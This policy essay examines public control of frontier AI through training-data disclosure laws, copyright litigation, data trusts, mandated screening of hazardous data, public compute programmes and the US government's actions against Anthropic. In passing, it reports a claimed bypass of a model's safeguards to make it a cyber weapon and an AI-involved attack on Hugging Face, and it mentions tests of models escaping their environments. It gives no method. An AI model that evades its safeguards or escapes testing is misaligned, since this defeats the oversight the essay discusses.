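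The summaries contain little that an outsider could use. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is seven pages long and names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It lists categories of websites, such as patent repositories and government resources, rather than the sites themselves. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists similar categories and adds that the sites include .com, .org and .net addresses. AI Accountability Lab's evaluation, *Claude Opus 5*, accepted the company's description of its crawlers but not its description of what they had collected.

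The reported dataset sizes are also too vague to check a report on compute. OpenAI ticked the highest of three ranges for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens". The example model would need about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP if it were trained on 11 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion. That is little more than a quarter as much compute, but its developer would tick the same box.

In August the lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Smaller developers of open models, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, got the best grades in the lab's December list, so a good summary is possible. They may have fewer trade secrets to protect and less reason to fear a lawsuit.

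For safety, the template's larger weakness is that developers can complete it without disclosing whether they trained their models on instructions for breaking into software or handling a dangerous virus. They must describe how they removed illegal content, but such instructions may be legal.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of any size that offer generative AI to the state's residents. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists twelve items to disclose, including who owns the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. Developers must also state whether and why they cleaned the data. This could reveal whether a company had removed weapons material, but only if the state insisted on a specific answer. Disclosures so far have been general. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) found that neither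 OpenAI nor Anthropic had identified specific datasets.

The law sets no penalties of its own, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. xAI is challenging the law, arguing that California is forcing it to speak and to give away trade secrets. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law for the company. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI had not described its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

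In a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compares the required summary to an ingredient label. A label helps shoppers decide what to buy, but it doesn't help people harmed by a product somebody else chose. Disclosure would help them only if a regulator or legislature acted on the information.

### What copyright can and can't do

Copyright claims can cost developers a lot of money. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). That is about eleven times the estimated cost of renting chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run. Such a payment compensates copyright holders for the copying but does not affect how dangerous the next model may be.

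American courts have not settled whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work. Two California judges found in June 2025 that such training was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission, though one added that training without permission would often be illegal. Authors who lost to Meta in one of those rulings have asked to appeal, citing conflicting decisions, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

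The first American appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use came on September 29, 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS Intelligence had trained a competing search tool on headnotes from the legal database Westlaw, short summaries of points in court decisions. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called this "an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were creative enough for protection and that ROSS's use was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly and used them for a very similar purpose. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong, the principle that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

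The ruling may not help novelists or newspapers much. Before the decision, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that ROSS's tool did not generate text, that headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and that the two companies competed more directly than the parties in most other AI cases. A court could therefore accept the decision and still find that training a chatbot on novels is fair use.

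If courts required permission to train on copyrighted work, owners could refuse it, and some developers would have to train on less data. That might slow AI development, but it would affect harmless translation models as much as dangerous models. It would also favour the richest companies, which can best afford licences. And since copyright protects wording and not facts, a developer could pay someone to rewrite a virology manual and then train on the new version.

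### Licensing, withdrawing and holding data together

Collective licensing would spare owners from negotiating one by one. An organisation like those that collect royalties for songwriters could sell developers a single licence and share out the money. Suppose it charged one cent per thousand tokens. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens would pay $100 million, which would come to $1 each if split equally among 100 million writers.

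The power to refuse to license training data could matter more than the payments. A licensing organisation could deal only with developers that accept outside safety tests, so a payment scheme would also become a check on risk. But its members would be copyright owners, so people who publish nothing would have no vote. Competition authorities might also object if competing owners jointly refused to license their work.

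People can withdraw their data without a licensing organisation. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, although this works only if the crawler complies. OpenAI says its crawler is designed to respect these instructions, while Anthropic says its crawler does so "where appropriate". Chatbot users can often refuse to let the company train on their conversations. Anthropic used to train on them only with explicit permission, but since September 2025 users have had to opt out, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

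A boycott by ordinary web authors would have to be enormous to have much effect. Losing a tenth of its tokens would barely affect the example model. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, losing half would raise its predicted loss by 0.014, and losing nine-tenths would raise it by 0.058, provided the developer had no old copies to fall back on. But the formula treats every token as equally useful, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of losing data that has no substitute. A few hundred specialists who write medical training examples could probably demand more from a developer than a million bloggers could, at least until the developer found replacements. They might use that power to demand safety tests, or just higher pay.

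A public data trust would let public officials make the decision. Huq (2022), in *The Public Trust in Data*, proposes that American states and cities create such trusts to govern personal data. A trust that controlled medical records could let researchers look for early signs of disease while forbidding insurers to use the results to reject customers. That condition addresses the harm in Kasy's example, which differential privacy does not prevent.

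A data trust, like a website owner, can't take back copies of its data once developers have them. It could avoid handing out copies by keeping the records on its own computers, running developers' approved programs there and releasing only the results. This would give the public control over new uses of medical or city data. For frontier models, it would matter mainly if the trust held data that was both dangerous and hard to find elsewhere, such as detailed results from experiments on viruses.

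### Requiring developers to remove dangerous material

Lawmakers could also require developers to remove hazardous material before training. Moonshot did this voluntarily for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its open-weight model from October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the screened model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor.

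Screening training data probably works less well against hacking because hacking draws on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for ordinary coding. Screening should work better against knowledge that appears in few places, such as an unusual laboratory method. Even then, someone who has the missing document can give it to the model with a question. With an open-weight model, a user could also restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

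Filters also make mistakes. Suppose one token in a million of the example model's data is dangerous, which comes to 40 million tokens. A filter that catches 99% of them would still leave 400,000, enough to fill several books. If it also wrongly removed 0.1% of harmless text, it would delete 40 billion tokens, or about a thousand harmless tokens for each dangerous one. Losing them would barely affect the model's general ability, but they might include much of what security staff and vaccine researchers need.

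A regulator could manage some of this by naming a short list of forbidden categories and allowing separate models for vetted defenders. Inspectors could plant samples in the data to measure how much the filter misses, then test the finished model for the skills that screening should have reduced. But a developer could still train on a second, unscreened dataset. Trusted execution environments might eventually let inspectors verify which data a developer used, but they can't yet do so for frontier training.

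Of the data instruments, required screening would give the public the clearest say over risk, because elected representatives could decide which knowledge is too dangerous to include in training data. They could also misuse that power by screening out political material. A law limited to named weapons and attack methods, with a right to challenge additions in court, would reduce that danger. The law would also need an exact test of compliance. Moonshot's model still scored 81% after screening, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was low enough to release the weights, which nobody could recall afterward.

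## Supplying computing power publicly

The measures described so far apply to chips or data that the government does not hold. A government can also buy computing power, or pay others to provide it, and then decide who uses it and on what terms. This takes a budget but no new authority over private companies.

Supporters of public computing power have three aims. Some want scientists to be able to use chips their universities can't afford. Others want a public model that competes with private ones, which would require enough computing power to train the model, run the experiments behind it and answer its users' questions. A third aim is to attach safety conditions, such as outside tests before release, to the use of public chips. The first two aims can conflict with the third, because wider access to advanced chips means that more people could train something dangerous, and a public laboratory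 trying to keep up with OpenAI would face some of the same pressure to cut corners on safety as OpenAI's private rivals.

### The American research resource

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 as a pilot to give researchers access to AI resources. Federal agencies, universities and companies contribute computing time, data and models to the pilot, which did not build a large new cluster. NSF counts more than 25 private partners, and GovExec (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

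In September 2026 NSF made the pilot a long-term programme and awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the application website, support users and coordinate the partners. The award does not pay for research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Even if all $35 million went to computing power, it would cover only about a quarter of the estimated rent for one 10^26 FLOP training run.

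Researchers get computing time on NAIRR through a monthly allocation cycle separate from NSF's grant competitions, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post by Granted, a company that advises grant applicants. NAIRR's goals include AI security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), so safety research fits its purpose. But NAIRR depends partly on computing time donated by the companies whose models most need outside study, and those companies can presumably stop donating it.

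### California's unfunded plan

California's CalCompute has been planned but not built. The state's transparency act, SB 53, calls for a publicly owned cloud platform with its own expert staff, housed within the University of California if possible. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the platform is meant for AI research and safety testing.

The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, leaves open who would get to use the public computing power and requires a 14-member consortium to recommend a process for choosing users and projects. The state's secretary of government operations would appoint eight members, four from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. Legislative leaders would appoint the other six, three from labour organisations and three from groups such as consumer advocates. People outside the AI industry would therefore have a formal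 role in proposing the rules for access.

However, these provisions take effect only when the legislature funds them, and the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026. An independent community group then formed its own consortium with the approval of the Government Operations Agency, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). The consortium includes researchers from seven Californian universities and plans to report by January 1, 2027. Until the statute takes effect, the legislature's leaders have no right to appoint anyone to it.

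The agency published its own recommendations in November. It wants CalCompute to give independent researchers enough computing power to test advanced models, funded by a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to outside assessors. If those fees came to $100 million a year, a 10% surcharge would raise $10 million, enough to rent about 570 H100s all year at $2 per chip-hour. That many chips would be useful for testing but far too few to compete with a large developer.

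The state has so far relied on private AI for everyday use. In June it negotiated half-price access to Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for its agencies. Some Californian colleges are trying to depend less on such contracts. In *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, Echelman (2026) reports that they are designing rivals to ChatGPT while still working with commercial providers.

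### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union's plan is far bigger. In July 2026 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). That makes at least 600,000 in all. The expected investment is €30 billion ($34 billion at the rate used by DW, 2026), of which private investors would provide €20 billion.

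Private consortia will build and operate the sites. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the public will mainly be a customer that promises in advance to buy computing time. The tender caps the EU's commitment at 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match its contribution. If the EU and the states each paid 17%, the public would cover about a third of that cost. The EU has committed only €1 billion so far. Another €4 billion depends on its post-2027 budget, which the member states have not yet agreed.

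In return, the EU and the states receive a share of each site's capacity for five years. Each state decides how to use its part, according to EuroHPC JU's answers to questions submitted before the call. The operator can sell the rest to customers anywhere in the world. Open Future points out that these customers may include hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies whose dominance in Europe the plan is supposed to reduce. If the public received a third of the capacity for its third of the cost, private operators would choose who uses the other two-thirds.

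The safety conditions are still vague. AI developed at the sites will follow EU standards on safety, security, data protection and ethics, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. Many of these standards would apply anyway to a model sold in Europe. The contracts for computing time could also cover models still in research, which the AI Act leaves out.

The bidding has been slow. Brussels moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3 after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It then gave bidders for the four smaller sites until February 4, 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for the three larger sites stayed at December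 3. Nokia, Telia and three other companies did announce a joint Nordic-Baltic bid in November, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

Selected sites must start operating within 18 months of signing a contract, so a site whose contract is signed in mid-2027 might not open until the end of 2028. In the first phase, each of the four smaller sites would have at least 25,000 chips, according to Agence Europe, as many as Europe's most powerful AI computing centre has today. The larger sites would start with up to twice that number.

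### How public and private scale compare

The table compares the gigafactories with private developers in H100-equivalents. The bidders will buy chips that are faster than H100s, so each gigafactory chip is counted as 2.3 H100s, on the assumption that this is how much faster they will be. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are Epoch AI's estimates.

| | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Seven gigafactories, first phase | About 250,000 | 0.58 million |
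| Seven gigafactories, full size | 600,000 | 1.38 million |
| Public share at full size, if 34% | 204,000 | 0.47 million |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Mixed types | 1.19 million |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Mixed types | 1.74 million |

At full size, the seven sites together would have about four-fifths of the compute that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute doubled each year after that, which is much slower than it grew in 2025, it would reach 13.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, ten times the gigafactories' total. The sites may well install faster chips than the table assumes, but even if those chips were twice as fast, OpenAI would still have five times as much compute.

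At $2 per chip-hour, renting as much computing power as OpenAI had in December 2025 would cost about $30 billion a year. The whole European programme, including private investors' contributions, comes to $34 billion.

A public body could still train a large model. One of the smaller gigafactories would have about 172,500 H100-equivalents at full size, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 17 days at the useful speed assumed in earlier examples. Using only a third of the site, the run would take about 50 days. The rest of the work, mainly experiments and running the finished model for users, costs more than the training run. A public developer could probably afford a good model some way behind the frontier, but would struggle to stay at the frontier while also serving the whole population.

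### The case for a public option

People were already arguing for public AI in 2023. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) set out a detailed American proposal in *How public AI can strengthen democracy*. They want a federal agency to develop general-purpose models and offer them to everyone in the country at a reasonable price. Companies could still sell private models, as insurers sell private health insurance alongside a public plan, but they would have to match the public model's price, quality and ethical standards. In a shorter essay, *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier says public AI should counterbalance corporate AI rather than replace it.

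Under the proposal, the government could hire contractors for much of the work but would keep the main design decisions. It would choose the training data, the feedback that shapes the model's behaviour, and whose interests to protect when the model might cause harm. According to Kasy, owners determine what an AI system is for through similar choices. The government could use public-domain works, licensed material and data that citizens had agreed to share, and employ human raters on decent terms. Voters would then have some influence over at least one widely used model.

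Competition from such a model could plausibly improve things customers notice, such as price, privacy and reliability. It would put much less pressure on a company to reduce risks to outsiders, because they don't choose between models.

The cost has also risen since 2024. Sanders and colleagues suggested an agency about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a yearly budget of $1.65 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, that entire budget would rent about 94,000 H100s for a year, or about one-eighteenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. An agency of that size could build useful models, but its computing power would no longer be comparable to that of a large private developer.

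They admit that the Webb space telescope cost billions of dollars more than planned and arrived decades late, but argue that private projects overrun too, and that a government can persist through failures that would make a company give up. This defence works better for telescopes than for AI models, because a late telescope can still see distant galaxies, while a language model that arrives two years late will compete with much better ones.

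### Dependence on suppliers and politicians

Public ownership doesn't remove dependence on the companies that make chips. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the gigafactories obtain hardware. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that a plan for European independence will still run on American chips. Installed chips do give Europe some protection. Customers everywhere lost access to two models because of the June order against Anthropic, whereas a European operator could keep using the chips it already had. But an American export ban could stop it from adding more or replacing them.

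A government that controls a public model might also misuse it. The officials who choose its data and instruct its raters could favour the ruling party's account of events, or refuse computing time to researchers who criticise them. Sanders and colleagues recognise that the political climate changes, and write that essential technology can't be "uprooted and replanted every four to eight years". They propose entrusting it to institutions that act in good faith, but this describes the goal more than how to achieve it.

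NAIRR's history is mildly reassuring on this point. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for the pilot, and the programme survived both the change of president and the order's revocation. But its purpose has shifted a little. One of the San Diego centre's leaders now describes the new operations centre as aligned with the Genesis Mission, the current White House's programme to speed up science with AI. A public research service can apparently outlast one government, but a chatbot that answers voters' questions about that government seems less likely to.

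### What it changes about private risk

Publicly supplied computing power is most useful for independent testing. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of model access to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI provided the access free, and METR did the work with a model from the same family as those involved in the attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Such an arrangement makes even a fair investigator look less independent. One per cent of the EU's firm commitment to the gigafactories, about $11 million, would pay for 28 investigations of that size. Testing is much cheaper than building a rival to OpenAI, so it is the better use of a small public budget.

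Public chips would have let METR analyse the evidence with an open-weight model instead. But METR would still have needed OpenAI's permission to access the company's internal records and model weights. A testing programme therefore also needs a legal right of access, like the one the FRONTIER Act would give assessors.

A public laboratory could also set an example by training without live internet access, monitoring its models throughout and publishing what these precautions cost. If monitoring cost about as little as OpenAI estimates, other companies would have a harder time arguing that it was too expensive, and a legislature would have better evidence for making it compulsory.

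Safety conditions have a narrower effect, because a developer that dislikes them can rent chips elsewhere. Suppose a public provider charged $1 per chip-hour while the market price was $2. The discount would save a developer about $70 million on a 10^26 FLOP run, so it would accept outside tests and delays only if they cost less than that. A university group with no other way to get chips would accept much stricter terms, but it is much less likely to train a dangerous frontier model.

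Public buyers could not prevent private developers from getting chips either. The gigafactories' 1.38 million H100-equivalents would be about a tenth of the AI compute in use worldwide at the end of 2025, and that total is growing fast. OpenAI and Anthropic could still rent from other companies on whatever terms they agreed. They might even rent from a gigafactory, since the operators may sell to customers outside Europe. European public money would then help pay for the kind of training run that worries supporters of public control.

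## Who exercises the power and what restrains it

Public money can't stop a private company's reckless training run, so most of the measures described so far would let officials inspect companies, set conditions or cut off their chips. Government control of this kind is different from democratic control, in which the people affected, or bodies answerable to them, make the decisions. An official acting lawfully for an elected president could restrict a model by private letter without explaining the decision to anyone it affects.

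People abroad have even less say. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the US government's power to restrict models a "kill switch" when it restricted two of Anthropic's in June 2026. Their constituents lost access to the models but could not vote in American elections. A national body can be answerable to its own citizens, but a frontier model can also put people in other countries at risk.

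### The bodies that could decide

| Body | Speed | Expertise | Answerable to | Likeliest route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Months or years | Staff and witnesses | Voters | Lobbying and donations |
| Executive agency | Hours or days | Specialists and classified information | A president or minister | Political orders, jobs in industry |
| Independent regulator | Weeks or months | Specialists | The law and the courts | Jobs in industry, reliance on company data |
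| Citizens' panel chosen by lot | Months | Witnesses | Nobody after it disbands | Choice of question and witnesses |
| Delegated voting | Days or weeks, once set up | Whoever voters trust | Voters, who can take votes back | A few people who collect many votes |
| Licensed private body | Days or weeks | Specialists | The agency that licenses it | Developers who pick the most lenient |

A legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, because voters can remove its members. But it is far too slow to rule on individual models. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new frontier models in the summer of 2026, while the House had yet to vote on pending AI bills.

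An executive agency can act within hours, but it needs people who understand frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this expertise barely exists outside the companies the agency would evaluate. Staff would come from those companies and might hope to return, so the institute wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before they go back. An independent regulator would have the same staffing problem. Its leaders serve fixed terms, which makes it harder for a president to punish them for an unwelcome decision, but also harder for voters to change how much risk the regulator accepts.

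The panels chosen by lot that Kasy favours would usually reflect a clear majority of the population but often miss a narrow one. If 60% of the population holds a view, a panel of 99 has about a 98% chance of containing a majority for it, but at 51% the chance is only about 58%. Real panels are less representative than this because many people decline the invitation, and they also depend on whoever picks the witnesses. A panel seems well suited to judging how much pandemic risk would be worth a faster search for new medicines, but is much less suited to deciding whether a particular model can escape its test environment.

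Under delegated voting, also called liquid democracy, people can vote on an issue themselves or give their vote to somebody they trust. This lets a busy voter rely on an expert without giving that person a seat for several years. Delegation can also concentrate power quickly. Suppose that out of a million voters, 200,000 delegate to one well-known scientist, 300,000 vote directly and the rest abstain. The scientist then holds 40% of the votes cast and needs just over 50,000 of the other 300,000 votes to win.

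Licensed private bodies are the least democratic option on the list, though they may be quick and well informed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the April 2025 proposal to regulate companies instead of models, would have the government license private organisations to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those certified would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The government could withdraw the licence of an organisation that certified carelessly, but people harmed in the meantime would have lost one of their few ways to hold a developer responsible. The FRONTIER Act also relies on private assessors, but makes assessment compulsory.

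Changing a body's members does little if somebody else can ignore its decisions. Aviv Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework, published in 2025, therefore ranks organisations by how much power they have handed to a democratic process. At the lowest level, the organisation decides alone. At higher levels, it consults the public, then treats the process's decisions as binding, and eventually lets the process choose which questions to take up. A carefully selected panel would still rank low if a ministry or an AI company could disregard its advice.

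### What OpenAI means by democratic

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its blueprint for a federal framework, on June 2, 2026. The blueprint argues that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules, and that no single laboratory should determine the pace of AI development. Under the proposal, Congress would turn the common parts of state safety laws into a national law that would override the state laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, would eventually evaluate the most capable models before release.

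After the evaluation, the developer would still decide whether to release the model. It would have to publish the findings and explain its response, and it could still be liable for severe harm. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. On the Democracy Levels scale, this arrangement is closer to consultation than to a binding public decision.

Kasy would also object that OpenAI's blueprint leaves companies in charge of data and compute. He thinks democratic control requires the people affected to help choose what an AI system is for, and that this requires a say over those inputs. Under the blueprint, representative government would manage the most severe risks. Calling this "democratic" is defensible, since elected representatives would write the law, but the law would leave the most important decision about each model with its developer.

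The Institute for Security and Technology examined the blueprint clause by clause and doubted that the evaluation would restrain anyone. If CAISI had two teams and each took 30 days to evaluate a model, they could complete about 24 evaluations a year. If five developers each released six models that year, six of the 30 would reach the public without a finished evaluation. Developers might also hold back a doubtful model until a month when the evaluators were busy. The institute suggested extending the deadline for a limited time instead of granting automatic permission.

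It also warns that developers would help create the measurements CAISI used to judge them. There is no accepted way yet to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development, so whoever designs the tests will largely determine which models count as dangerous. The institute accepts that CAISI needs industry's knowledge but wants it to publish its methods and keep the final say over them. It adds that government staff could do the assessments themselves because there are only about five frontier laboratories, and that this may be quicker than building an industry of private assessors. Timing is also a problem, because Congress could cancel the state laws years before the federal tests were ready.

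The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market campaign group, rejects the goal of democratic control. Its paper *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* (McGarry, 2026) responds to an OpenAI white paper that called for a democratic process to shape AI's future. McGarry argues that a government acts through officials who belong to a temporary coalition and can use force against people who disagree, and never as a collective "we". He would leave most questions to markets, families, churches and other private associations, so that different people can choose differently. Borrowing from Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy, he presents even a company like Anthropic as a useful counterweight to the state.

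McGarry is right that a majority, or the officials acting in its name, can oppress people. His remedy works for choices that people can make separately, such as which chatbot to use, but not for a risk that everyone shares, such as an engineered pandemic. He accepts that public policy has to answer some questions for everyone, and how to handle catastrophic risk seems to be one of them. A company that controls a million chips is also hard to call a voluntary association, at least for the people who bear the risk without having joined.

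### The supply-chain designation

McGarry's best evidence is the US government's treatment of Anthropic. The company supplied its Claude models to the Defense Department under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

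On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it did not. That label is meant for suppliers that might let an adversary spy on or sabotage government systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Biden administration had used the same Act to collect safety reports from developers. A law that looks like a modest way to gather information can therefore also let the government demand the technology.

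President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| Measure | Legal basis | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
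| Orders of February 27 and first designation | Mainly 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence supply chains | No federal use of Claude, no contractor business with Anthropic | Ruled unlawful on August 27 |
| Second designation, March 3 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal purchasing | No Anthropic products in covered Pentagon purchases | Upheld on September 25, request for rehearing pending in November |
| Commerce Department letter, June 12 | Export control law | Licence needed for any foreign national to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Lifted on June 30 |

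In the Californian case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum written after two of them. The Pentagon had argued mainly that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude once the military had installed it, but by the time of the ruling nobody disputed that Anthropic had no such access. The Pentagon's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and exceeded its powers under the law on supply-chain risks.

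She also noted that Hegseth had proposed declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards. The ruling did not require the military to buy Claude. The Pentagon could have ended its contract and chosen another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second designation. It held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to block uses that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement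 of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still listed as ongoing in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of defence work, but Lin's ruling prevents it from enforcing the wider boycott. How far the courts limit the government's power depends heavily on which law officials choose, as shown when two courts examined closely related measures against the same company and disagreed about whether the government had violated its constitutional rights.

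The Pentagon's position has a democratic basis, since voters choose the president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A senior official said the military would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, likewise argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The democratic argument is a good reason for the military to buy its AI elsewhere, but it doesn't justify barring a contractor from using Claude for civilian work.

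### The June export order

The Commerce Department issued the June measure, though it is often attributed to the White House. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. The department used an "is informed" letter, with which its Bureau of Industry and Security can privately tell a company that it now needs an export licence. Officials don't have to publish a proposed rule or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never on this scale.

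The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and the legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But a person who uses Fable online receives only its answers, not its weights or code, and the bureau had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

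In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more willing to accept the government's authority, although he had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals case over the Pentagon's designation. He thought export law fitted the model's weights best and might cover dangerous answers, such as working cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign use would be harder to defend. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such access.

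The facts were also disputed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and make it work as a cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its compute providers. If so, a compute provider prompted the government to act against its own customer. It may have had good evidence, but a system that relies on such companies for warnings has to allow for their commercial interests.

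Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had assessed the risk itself (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The June executive order describes early government testing as voluntary, but developers who heard his answer might reasonably doubt that it is.

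That same month, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic got the controls lifted by agreeing to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on arrangements for Mythos, Fable and future models. The Commerce Department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had in effect received a conditional licence whose terms no legislature had approved.

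Ordinary litigation is a weak restraint on a short ban, even if the government eventually loses. One company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the letter in court on June 23, but the department lifted the export controls a week later, after only 18 days. In the Pentagon dispute, a judge first ruled 27 days after the February orders, which is fast for a complicated case but longer than the export controls lasted.

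The June letter may have been a hasty response to a real danger, and a government that cannot act within hours is of little use in an emergency. The Pentagon's orders were worse, because the government was both the customer in the dispute and the authority punishing the supplier, and the restrictions it objected to were meant to prevent dangerous uses. Control over compute would make such pressure more effective, because a department that could tell cloud companies to withhold chips would not have needed to persuade hundreds of contractors to drop Claude.

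### Legal limits on compelled reports and searches

American law gives agencies considerable power to demand reports. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a demand is generally valid if it is within the agency's legal authority, reasonably specific and relevant to its inquiry. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the court upheld rules that made banks keep records and report certain transactions. These decisions would probably support a law requiring know-your-customer checks by cloud companies and reports on very large training runs. Legal authority is the bigger difficulty, because the Biden-era proposals relied on laws that Congress wrote for defence production and foreign emergencies.

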